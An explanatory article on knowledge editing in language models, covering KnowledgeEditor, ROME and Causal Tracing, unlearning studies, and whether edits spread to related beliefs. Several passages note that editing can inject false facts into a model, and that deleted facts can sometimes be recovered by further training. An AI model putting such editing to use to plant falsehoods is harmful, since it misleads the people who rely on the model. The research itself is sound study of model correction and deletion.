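# Nicola De Cao's knowledge editing, and whether editing can correct what language models say and do

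## What did De Cao propose, and how does his method change a fact?

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model says about one chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from large amounts of text. It also picks up facts from that text, some of which are false or later go out of date. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) defined the task and a set of measures for it, and built KnowledgeEditor, a second neural network that computes the change to make to the language model.

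Nicola De Cao did this work as a doctoral student supervised by Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov. He defended his thesis, *Entity Centric Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, at the University of Amsterdam on 14 May 2024. It is about how language models handle entities, the people, places and things that facts are about. By then he was at Google DeepMind, the affiliation he gives in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* by Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024).

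### How a language model holds a fact

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are set during training and determine its outputs. Most of them are in matrices. The models De Cao edited turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of 768 numbers, then pass these lists through layers of matrices to produce a prediction. Training measures the prediction's error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

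Both models were transformers, the standard design for language models, which stack two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, three separate weight matrices produce three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives the token a weighted average of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine where a token gets information from, and the values contain that information. An MLP layer processes each token separately by multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a simple non-linear function, and multiplying the result by another matrix.

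In a database, anyone with access can find the cell that holds the capital of Namibia and overwrite it without changing the others. A transformer has no such cell; De Cao and colleagues describe its knowledge as stored non-locally, across many parameters and components, and the same parameters help produce countless other answers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a later paper on editing, adds that a model's answers depend on how the question is phrased, which makes it hard even to list what the model knows. Retraining on corrected text would repair a fact, but few can afford it. Fine-tuning on only the corrected fact costs little but does nothing to protect the other answers.

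### The task and its measures

A model with parameters θ gives the answer f(x; θ) to an input x. An edit starts from a triple ⟨x, y, a⟩, where y is the model's current answer to x and a is the desired answer. The task is to find new parameters θ′ for the same architecture so that f(x; θ′) = a. The answers to x and its rewordings, which form the set P, should all become a, while the answers to other inputs, which form the set O, should stay the same.

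In the 2021 paper's running example, a question-answering model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, followed by "Nigeria" and "Nibia". The correct answer, "Windhoek", is not among its top five. After the edit, "Windhoek" ranks first with a score of −0.07 (closer to zero is better), and the next candidate scores −1.50. The answer to a reworded question, "How is Namibia's capital city called?", also changes to "Windhoek". The model still gives Moscow as the capital of Russia, with a score of −0.56 compared with −0.55 before the edit, though Ufa and Nashville swap places lower in the list.

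De Cao and colleagues measure an editing method in four ways:

- Success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives a for x.
- Retain accuracy is the share of inputs in O on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.
- Equivalence accuracy is the share of rewordings in P that now get the answer a.
- Performance deterioration is one minus the ratio of the edited model's test accuracy to the original's.

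Retain accuracy detects changes that the last of these measures can miss, because a model's test score stays the same if one wrong answer becomes right for each right answer that becomes wrong. Earlier work on the problem had not measured retention.

Under the definition in words, an answer should change whenever a revised fact bears on it. The definition in symbols differs because it uses a set, O, of answers to preserve, and in the experiments O is the rest of the data set. An answer that ought to follow from the new fact, such as the city where Namibia's parliament sits, would therefore count as one to preserve.

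### From a triple to new weights

KnowledgeEditor is a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs another network's parameters or, as here, changes to them. It takes a triple and returns a shift Δθ, so the edited parameters are θ′ = θ + Δθ.

1. The editor joins the texts of x, y and a with separators and runs them through a small LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence token by token, here in both directions. Another small network condenses the result into one vector h, a numerical summary of the requested edit.
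2. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient of the loss L(θ; x, a), the loss when a is the target. For each weight matrix W this is a matrix G of the same shape.
3. For each W, five small networks turn h into four vectors, α, β, γ and δ, and a single number η. These fix the change to W:

ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ G + B), where A = softmax(α) ⊗ γ and B = softmax(β) ⊗ δ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⊗ builds a matrix from two vectors by multiplying every entry of one with every entry of the other. Softmax rescales a vector into positive numbers that sum to one, and σ maps η into the range from 0 to 1. So A rescales the gradient entry by entry and, since γ can be negative, can reverse its direction. B adds a shift. The factor σ(η) controls the size of the update, so the matrix barely changes when σ(η) is close to zero.

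This indirect construction greatly reduces how much the network has to output. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and a network that predicted each one separately would be enormous. KnowledgeEditor outputs only 3,073 values: two vectors of 768 numbers for A, two for B, and one number for the gate. The gradient supplies the remaining detail. De Cao and his colleagues found that without the gradient, training on fact-checking took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy, and training on question answering never reached it.

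A and B are economical because they have rank one, meaning that every row in a matrix is a multiple of the same row, but this also limits the patterns they can express. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which proposed a rival editor, offers the plausible hypothesis that this restriction is why KnowledgeEditor did badly on an editing task built from Wikitext.

### Training the editor

An untrained editor would produce useless shifts. Training adjusts the editor's own parameters φ over many sample edits, each of which starts from the same original model. For each triple the aim is to make the loss on the wanted answer small, summed over x and its rewordings, subject to a limit C ≤ m on the disturbance elsewhere:

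C = Σ p(c | x′, θ) · log [ p(c | x′, θ) / p(c | x′, θ′) ], summed over every x′ in O and every possible answer c

This is a sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the edited model assigns every answer the same probability as the original did. Because it compares whole distributions, it preserves the model's confidence as well as its top answer.

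Exact optimization under this limit is intractable, so De Cao and his colleagues add the limit to the loss as a penalty and increase the penalty's weight during training for as long as C exceeds m. They estimate C on random samples of other inputs. Free-text answers have endless possible outputs, so for these they use only the likely candidates found by searching the model's outputs.

The margin m should be as small as possible, but training may never converge if m starts too small. De Cao and colleagues therefore started with a larger value and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of validation edits, until it reached a floor. They lowered m from 0.1 to 0.001 for fact-checking and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for question answering.

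On four graphics cards, the editor took about a day to train for fact-checking and three days for question answering, whereas fine-tuning the original models had taken ten minutes and three hours, respectively. Once the editor is trained, each edit needs only one gradient and one pass through it. The editor receives x without any rewordings, so it must have learned during training how to apply the change to them.

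### What the 2021 tests found

De Cao and his colleagues tested the method on two models that were small even for their time. One was BERT base, with 110 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to judge claims from the FEVER fact-checking data set true or false. The other was BART base, with 139 million, which they had fine-tuned to answer short factual questions from the zsRE data set. Neither model could consult a document, so every answer had to come from its parameters. The editors had 54 and 67 million parameters, about half as many as the models they changed.

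For comparison, De Cao and his colleagues fine-tuned each model on the single fact, stopping when the answer changed or after 100 steps. They also tested a 2020 method by Chen Zhu and colleagues, which fine-tunes while capping how far any parameter may move. Finally, they trained a version of their own editor that limited the change in parameters (the L2 distance between θ and θ′) instead of the change in outputs. The table gives the main results in percent, with machine-made rewordings for both data sets.

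| Method | FEVER: success | FEVER: retained | FEVER: rewordings | zsRE: success | zsRE: retained | zsRE: rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 99.4 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 87.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 97.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, all layers | 100.0 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 95.6 | 76.4 |
| Editor with limit on parameters | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 46.7 | 97.2 |
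| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 86.5 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rewordings | 98.5 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 91.2 |

Fine-tuning all layers always installs the new answer, but on zsRE a single edit would also change about 3,245 of 10,000 unrelated answers, compared with 144 for KnowledgeEditor trained with rewordings. Fine-tuning only the first layer would change 857. On FEVER, however, that method carried the change over to fewer than half of the rewordings, so it had mostly altered the response to one specific wording.

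KnowledgeEditor had a lower success rate on zsRE partly because it had one attempt, while fine-tuning had up to a hundred. When De Cao's team let the version trained with rewordings repeat its edit until it worked, success rose to 99.6% and retention fell to 97.7%. Which method is best still depends on how much weight each measure gets. The team weighted the measures in 1,000 random ways, and their full method beat all the baselines in about 97% of them for fact-checking and 88% for question answering.

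The editor with a limit on parameters was the worst at preserving other answers. It retained 45.1% of the model's other verdicts on FEVER, and since FEVER has only two possible verdicts, a single edit reversed more than half of them. An L2 limit keeps θ′ near θ, but a transformer is highly non-linear, so a small parameter change in one direction can alter thousands of outputs while a larger change in another alters almost none. The L2 distance also doesn't depend on other inputs, so training doesn't penalize the editor for changing unrelated answers. The KL limit constrains the outputs themselves and lets the parameters move any distance.

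The same results show why retention had to be measured separately from accuracy. Fine-tuning all layers on zsRE changed a third of the answers but lowered test accuracy by only 4.5%. The BART model had answered only 22.1% of questions correctly before editing, and an edit can change many wrong answers without lowering accuracy.

Some features of the tests favor the editor or limit what the scores show. De Cao and his colleagues made rewordings by translating inputs into German and back, then discarded any on which the original model already gave a different answer, which removed the hardest cases for consistency. Scores were higher on the rewordings that people had written for zsRE, though, perhaps because machine-made ones are sometimes clumsy or change the meaning. The success rate also measures control over the model's answer, whether or not the new answer is true, because the target answers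 were seldom corrections. For FEVER, the researchers flipped the model's verdict. Since the model was right on 77.1% of claims, roughly three edits in four must have replaced a true verdict with a false one. For zsRE, they used the model's own runner-up answers, which are plausible but not necessarily true.

Each test also made only one edit, to a fresh copy of the model. De Cao reports in his thesis that other researchers later tried a batch of 75 edits, and KnowledgeEditor failed completely. The 2021 figures are best read as a first demonstration that a network can learn to make such changes.

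### The case for editing, and a warning

De Cao and his colleagues begin by arguing that few organizations can afford to retrain a large model whenever a fact, such as a head of state or a population figure, goes out of date. Anton Sinitsin and colleagues had earlier made models easier to edit by first training them specially for it. KnowledgeEditor doesn't require this preparation, so it can be applied to models that already exist.

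De Cao and colleagues want an edit to preserve the model's probabilities on other inputs as well as its answers. They argue that a company using the model may have analyzed and tested its predictions at length, and that other software may rely on its probabilities. An edit that shifted these outputs would require the company to test and calibrate again. The method only partly meets this goal. At a retention of 98.6%, about one answer in seventy still changes, and the company does not know in advance which.

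De Cao and his co-authors claim that editing can reduce harm, because developers can correct a model once somebody has found a problem. They also warn that malicious users could use it to inject false information into a model. Their own FEVER experiment shows that this works, since most of its edits installed a falsehood and nearly all of its edits succeeded. By 2024, De Cao had become more reserved about editing, writing that models built to be editable should prove more efficient than edits to arbitrary models after the fact.

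### Where the changes fell

KnowledgeEditor's training does not specify which parameters to alter, so De Cao and his coauthors also use it as a probe. If a trained editor keeps changing the same components, those components may be involved in how the model recalls facts. They averaged the size of the changes to each weight matrix in BART. Fine-tuning spread its changes almost evenly over the whole model, while KnowledgeEditor concentrated them in a small set of matrices, mainly those that produce the queries and keys of attention, especially in the lower layers.

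De Cao and colleagues call this surprising. Queries and keys determine which tokens the model draws on, while values carry content, so one might expect a new fact to go into the values. The edits also bore little relation to the raw gradient, which was largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer. The cosine similarity between the edits and the gradient was about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. De Cao and colleagues offer two explanations. The editor may have found directions that disturb other knowledge less, or the number may mean little, since almost any two directions in a space of so many dimensions are close to unrelated.

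De Cao and his colleagues describe this analysis as very limited and leave a proper study to others. It covers one small model, and it shows where changing the weights worked for this editor, which may not be where the model stores the fact. A year later, the editing method ROME wrote new facts into an MLP layer, a different part of the transformer.

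## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to change or delete it?

KnowledgeEditor's training determined which weights to change. For ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the designers instead looked first for the place where a model recalls facts, then wrote new facts there. They assumed that if certain weights hold the true answer, changing those weights is the best way to replace it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) call this assumption reasonable but show that it fails for the method ROME's designers used to find facts.

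### Causal Tracing

That method is Causal Tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced together with ROME. It damages the model's input and tests which internal state brings back the right answer. The method runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" through the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer produces for each token.
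2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies one saved state h back into its place, at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as normal.

The indirect effect of h is the probability of the right answer, o, that restoring it recovers:

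IE(h) = P(o | noisy subject, h restored) − P(o | noisy subject)

When Hase and colleagues traced this prompt, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring a state raised that probability to 0.501, the state's indirect effect would be 0.5. Researchers often restore several neighboring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and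 that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### How ROME writes a fact

ROME changes W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. It treats W as a store of key–value pairs (unrelated to the keys and values of attention). A vector representing a subject goes in as the key, and a vector carrying information about that subject comes out as the value. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model output "Paris".

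For the key, it averages the vectors that reach W at the subject's last token when the name follows various short random texts. For the value, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower. ROME then computes the new matrix in one step:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

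Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix C summarizes the keys the layer receives when the model processes Wikipedia text. With C in the formula, Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the old key-value pairs of any matrix that maps k\* to v\*.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in 100.0% of edits and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. A KnowledgeEditor trained on CounterFact did about as well on the edits and rewordings, but the true answer was more probable in only 6.9% of cases for similar subjects. De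 Cao's retain accuracy can miss this damage because it is measured on other inputs in general, while the damage is mainly to facts about similar subjects.

ROME edits the same layer for every fact, and Meng and his colleagues chose that layer from averaged traces. To check the choice, they tried editing at other layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which agreed with the traces. For ROME's successor, MEMIT, the designers used tracing to choose a range of six layers in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and they spread each change across those layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports a 96.7% success rate for 10,000 edits made at once, whereas KnowledgeEditor had failed at 75 edits.

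### Testing the assumption fact by fact

The layers where tracing finds the largest effects and the layers where editing succeeds can match on average but differ for individual facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time and found that many had their largest effects outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in the first three layers or in layers 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT still edit such facts successfully.

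The 652 facts came from CounterFact, and GPT-J completed all of them correctly, so there was something to locate. Hase and his co-authors used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before), where p is the probability of the new answer

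They compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there tended to be slightly harder to rewrite at that layer. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit.

A regression led to the same conclusion: the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Someone editing a model would therefore do better to choose a layer that works well on average than to rely on the trace of the particular fact.

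A weakness of this test is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on rewordings and on similar subjects. The results were also similar when they used GPT-2 XL, the zsRE questions that De Cao had used, or a localization method that sets states to zero instead of adding noise. They also tried other editing methods for which the choice of layer explained much less of the variance, and tracing still added little.

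Inserting a falsehood may have been the wrong task for testing whether tracing helps with editing, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants. In their example, the original task was to change the model's completion of "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" from "Spain" to "Sweden".

- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
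- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even though the subject is noisy, which copies the set-up of Causal Tracing.

Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variance. The link was clearest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, at about 3 points, but this task has little practical use. Tracing was also almost no help in Fact Erasure, which matters more because one would expect the location of a fact to help most in deleting it.

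### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can add enough to this total to override what five or ten other layers contribute. They think many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer stores a fact gives little reason to edit that layer rather than another.

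Hase and his co-authors do not test the idea, but they point out a difficulty with it. Later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily badly damages a transformer, so it ought to matter where information enters. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

Causal Tracing can still be right about how information flows, because it measures which states carry a fact while the model computes an answer, not where an edit works best. Meng and colleagues also used tracing to choose the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The 2023 experiments cover short English prompts about one simple kind of fact, in models of at most 6 billion parameters.

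Work from 2026 has mostly added to the doubts about using tracing to pick a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the layer tracing identifies can change when only the wording of the prompt changes. Tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are single examples, but ROME needs one layer per edit, and tracing gave three for the same fact. Designers of new editors still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, describes an editor that changes the run of neighboring layers with the largest summed indirect effect.

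*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much broader range of layers. Even the 0.98 is compatible with Hase's finding, because it comes from comparing layers, as Meng and colleagues did, whereas Hase asked whether tracing predicts which facts are easiest to edit at a given layer.

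### Deletion as a kind of editing

Unlearning means making a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities. Developers may want to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give four requirements. The model's answers to the chosen prompts should differ greatly from the unwanted ones, the change should carry over to rewordings of those prompts, its answers to other prompts should stay similar, and the procedure should take less computation than retraining. The first three requirements closely match De Cao's success rate, equivalence accuracy and retain accuracy.

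Because the tasks are so alike, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat deletion as an edit whose new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know":

f(x; θ′) = refusal if x is a question to forget, and f(x; θ) otherwise

Researchers deleted 40 facts from Llama 2 7B and measured the share of words in the right answer that still appeared in the model's answer. Before deletion the score was 0.82. After deletion with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts changes to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge, the score was 0.08 for the deleted facts and 0.69 for the retained ones. With gradient difference, a standard unlearning method that raises the loss on the facts to forget while training on the ones to keep, the scores were 0.30 and 0.62. ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model, with scores near zero for both deleted and retained facts.

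ROME and MEMIT worked poorly when they had to make many edits. Every deleted fact can have the same refusal as its new answer, so Li and colleagues joined questions in groups of five and made one edit for each group. Both methods then came close to AlphaEdit in a test with 80 facts. Editing worked less well on facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. After Li and colleagues taught Llama 2 the details of invented contracts and used AlphaEdit to delete some of them, the model's score on the details it should have kept fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

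These scores measure the model's answers, but a model can refuse to answer a question while its parameters still hold the fact. Patil, Hase and Bansal found in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) that people could still recover many facts after ROME was used to delete them.

### Does the location matter for deletion?

A deletion has to last, so where a fact is stored could matter more for deletion than for an ordinary edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that it does, provided the researcher locates the right components. They confirmed the doubts about Causal Tracing and related methods, which rate a component by its effect on the final output. Editing the components these methods picked out was often no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worse.

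Guo and his colleagues looked instead for the layers where a fact first enters the computation. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,567 athletes. After each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. Where the probe's accuracy rose sharply, the MLP layers must be adding the sport to the athlete's representation. Later layers only extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and his colleagues then fine-tuned only the MLP layers that add the sport, to give 16 or 64 athletes a different one.

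All the edits used the same sentence pattern, so a multiple-choice question could fairly test whether they had changed more than the response to that pattern. Edits to the lookup layers beat the other localized edits by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. This retraining brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information in models whose edits were guided by Causal Tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup layers.

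The probes suggest that this is because edits guided by tracing mainly changed how later layers used the original sport, which the early layers still represented almost perfectly. This is consistent with Hase's account of one layer overriding others. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit changes the answer, which is possible by editing almost any layer. Guo and colleagues examined whether the change survives a new question format or further training, and there editing the lookup layers had an advantage. The advantage was much smaller when the task was to reassign every player of a sport to golf. The retraining test was also uninformative for CounterFact, because the original facts hardly came back under any method.

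In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose where a model would store certain facts, so they didn't have to find the location. They first trained the model on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions about invented authors. Then they taught it the remaining 10% while updating only a random tenth of the value vectors, which are rows in the second matrix of each MLP layer. Finally, they tried to delete that 10% by changing those same vectors, and separately by changing a different random tenth.

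It made no detectable difference across two models and four unlearning methods. The balance between forgetting and retention was about the same either way, and every p-value was above 0.3. Lee and his co-authors then tried training the MLP layers directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the deleted facts. Training the wrong tenth worked about as well as training the right one.

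Boglioni and colleagues reached a different conclusion in July 2026 using a similar design. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and confined what the models learned about each group of people to its own random 5% of the eligible parameters. For each unlearning method, they estimated the probability that a randomly chosen parameter holding the data would show more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen parameter that did not hold it. A method whose changes are unrelated to where the data is stored would score 0.5. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it appeared from the model's outputs to have deleted the data well.

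They also gave a simple gradient method the true locations. It scored 0.915 and deleted e-mail addresses about as well as SimNPO, with less damage to the model's general abilities. After further training on other invented people, it leaked the fewest deleted addresses of any method, but for phone and driver's license numbers it was no more resistant than SimNPO.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of location by keeping the unlearning method the same, but they did not check whether the deletions survived further training. Boglioni and colleagues did check, but they compared their informed method with different algorithms, so some of its advantage may come from the algorithm. Together with Guo's results, these studies suggest that a developer can stop a model from giving an answer by changing almost any part of it, but that the deletion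 is more likely to last if the developer changes the parts where the knowledge originates. The evidence for the second point comes from facts that researchers had planted or whose mechanism they had worked out by hand, and nobody has that information about ordinary facts in commercial models.

Research on behavior has met the same problem. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes attempts to fix AI agents' failures by editing the components behind them, using records of when a human supervisor had to step in. Across five families of models, only one success held up when repeated. No quick measurement made beforehand could predict whether a localized edit would work better than training the model to imitate the supervisor's corrections.

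### Keeping the text out of training

If a text is left out of the training data, nothing from it has to be deleted from the model later. Boglioni and colleagues call filtering the data and retraining the most straightforward remedy for private information, but they rule it out because of its cost. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues avoid retraining by filtering out hazardous text before the model is first trained. They present this as a safeguard against tampering for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Further training can revive knowledge that an edit has only hidden, but someone who wanted a model to have the filtered knowledge would have to supply it.

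Filtering can't replace editing for most corrections, though, because the developer has to choose what to exclude before training starts. That is possible for a hazardous subject, but not for an error that users discover later or a fact that changes, such as who is head of state. Boglioni and colleagues propose a compromise for sensitive data that a developer wants to train on. They suggest confining it to chosen parameters from the start, so that its location is known if somebody later asks for its removal.

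## Does an edited model believe the new fact and act on it?

Under De Cao's definition, an edit must change the model's answer to one question and its rewordings. A person who learns that a country has moved its capital will also expect to find the parliament in the new city, and will fly there if they need an embassy. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the comparison gives a practical test. If an edit has changed a belief, the model's other answers and its actions should change wherever the new fact is relevant.

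### Ripple effects

Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, the term Roi Cohen and colleagues used in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If an edit makes a model say that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, the model should also give a new name when someone asks who the prime minister's wife is.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and measures how often such edits carry over. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B realistic updates, such as new company heads and government officials. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model recalled 96.5% of the new facts but correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions that depended on them. When it reasoned step by step before answering, it recalled only 17.5% of the new facts. ROME and MEMIT did worse.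 Ordinary fine-tuning on reworded questions about the same facts reached 86.5% on the dependent questions, so changing a model's parameters doesn't always leave it unable to use new facts. But on a second set of edits, many of them implausible (the official language of Japan becomes Swedish), fine-tuning reached only 23.7%.

Another 2026 benchmark generates its test questions automatically from logical rules. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. A program searches a database of facts for regularities and finds rules such as this one:

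spouse(X, Y) ∧ citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

A language model then turns the rule into a question about the nationality of Hobson's husband. In GPT-2 Large, a restricted form of fine-tuning scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the facts that were supposed to follow from them. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

This is weak evidence. The models are old and small, and they scored poorly even on the direct edits. The Knowledge Neurons method scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. Edits that mostly failed can't have had many consequences, so some of the questions about consequences probably measure something else. One of the sample questions is simply about Carl Sagan's occupation.

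The Hobson example has no clear right answer for the edited model. Spouses often share a citizenship, but not always, and if Hobson had become Australian, her husband might well have stayed British.

### What should follow from an edit?

Peter Hase, who had led the 2023 tests of Causal Tracing, wrote *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and other colleagues. The paper treats editing as a case of belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades without agreeing on a theory. The paper lists twelve open problems, four of which bear directly on whether an edited model believes the new fact.

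The first concerns background beliefs, illustrated by a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If only one is left and it turns out to be a green apple, that settles the question, but if there are billions, the apple is very weak evidence. Two rational agents who disagree about that number can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Similarly, a strange answer from an edited model might come from a bad edit, or it might follow sensibly from something else the model believes. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing study that checked which was the case.

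A new fact can also leave many possible worlds open. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. To test whether the edit worked, a tester would have to say how probable "Obama is American" should now be, and there is no agreed way to work that out. Much simpler edits raise the same difficulty. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead.

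An editing method also typically receives only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and an answer, such as "London", with no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this would ask who said it and what they meant. The prompt and answer also don't indicate whether the model should accept the claim at all. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but doubt false claims from users, and editing benchmarks do not distinguish these cases.

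The last of the four is whether there is a single set of beliefs to edit. A language model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree with one another. On one view, it simulates speakers who have beliefs but has none itself, with the context determining which speaker it simulates. An edit might then change what one simulated speaker says and leave the others as they were, which would explain why some edits fail when the context changes. But developers train chat models further to give truthful and consistent answers, which may give them something closer to one point of view. Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far this goes. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's general inability to stay consistent, or its imitation of its training text.

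They still consider editing necessary because developers need to be able to control a model's individual beliefs. They propose studying editing in a setting where the right response to an edit can be calculated.

### Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built such a setting by inventing a world with names and relations from Wikidata, a public database. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts in this world, where some properties made others more likely. Where a person studied affected their probable occupation, and where they were born affected their probable citizenship. The researchers then trained an 83-million-parameter model on these sentences alone until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts.

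They compared it with a Bayesian model, which holds a probability for every claim and updates it by the rules of probability. This ideal reasoner counts how often each claim appears in the same text. For a person's occupation it calculates:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school), summed over all the schools the person might have attended

An edit enters as additional evidence of a stated strength, so the formula gives the exact probability that every related claim should have afterward.

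One of the people in this world is Grace Stone Coates. In most of the training text about her education, she studied at "scions", and her most likely occupation is Hollywood producer. The edit changes her school to San Salvador University. If the evidence makes the new school 95% probable, the occupations of people who studied there get 95% of the weight in the sum, and her most likely occupation becomes politician. The edited language model gave the new school a high probability but did not infer the change in occupation. It also did not come to accept the sentence stating that "Grace Stone Coates educated at san salvador university" is true, although it had just learned to produce that claim.

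The same thing happened across the 5,000 test cases. Hase and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change to the second matrix of its MLP layers, a method that performs about as well as ROME. The edited model always gave the requested answer, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed a related fact about the same person, accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%, probably because the model kept its old answer.

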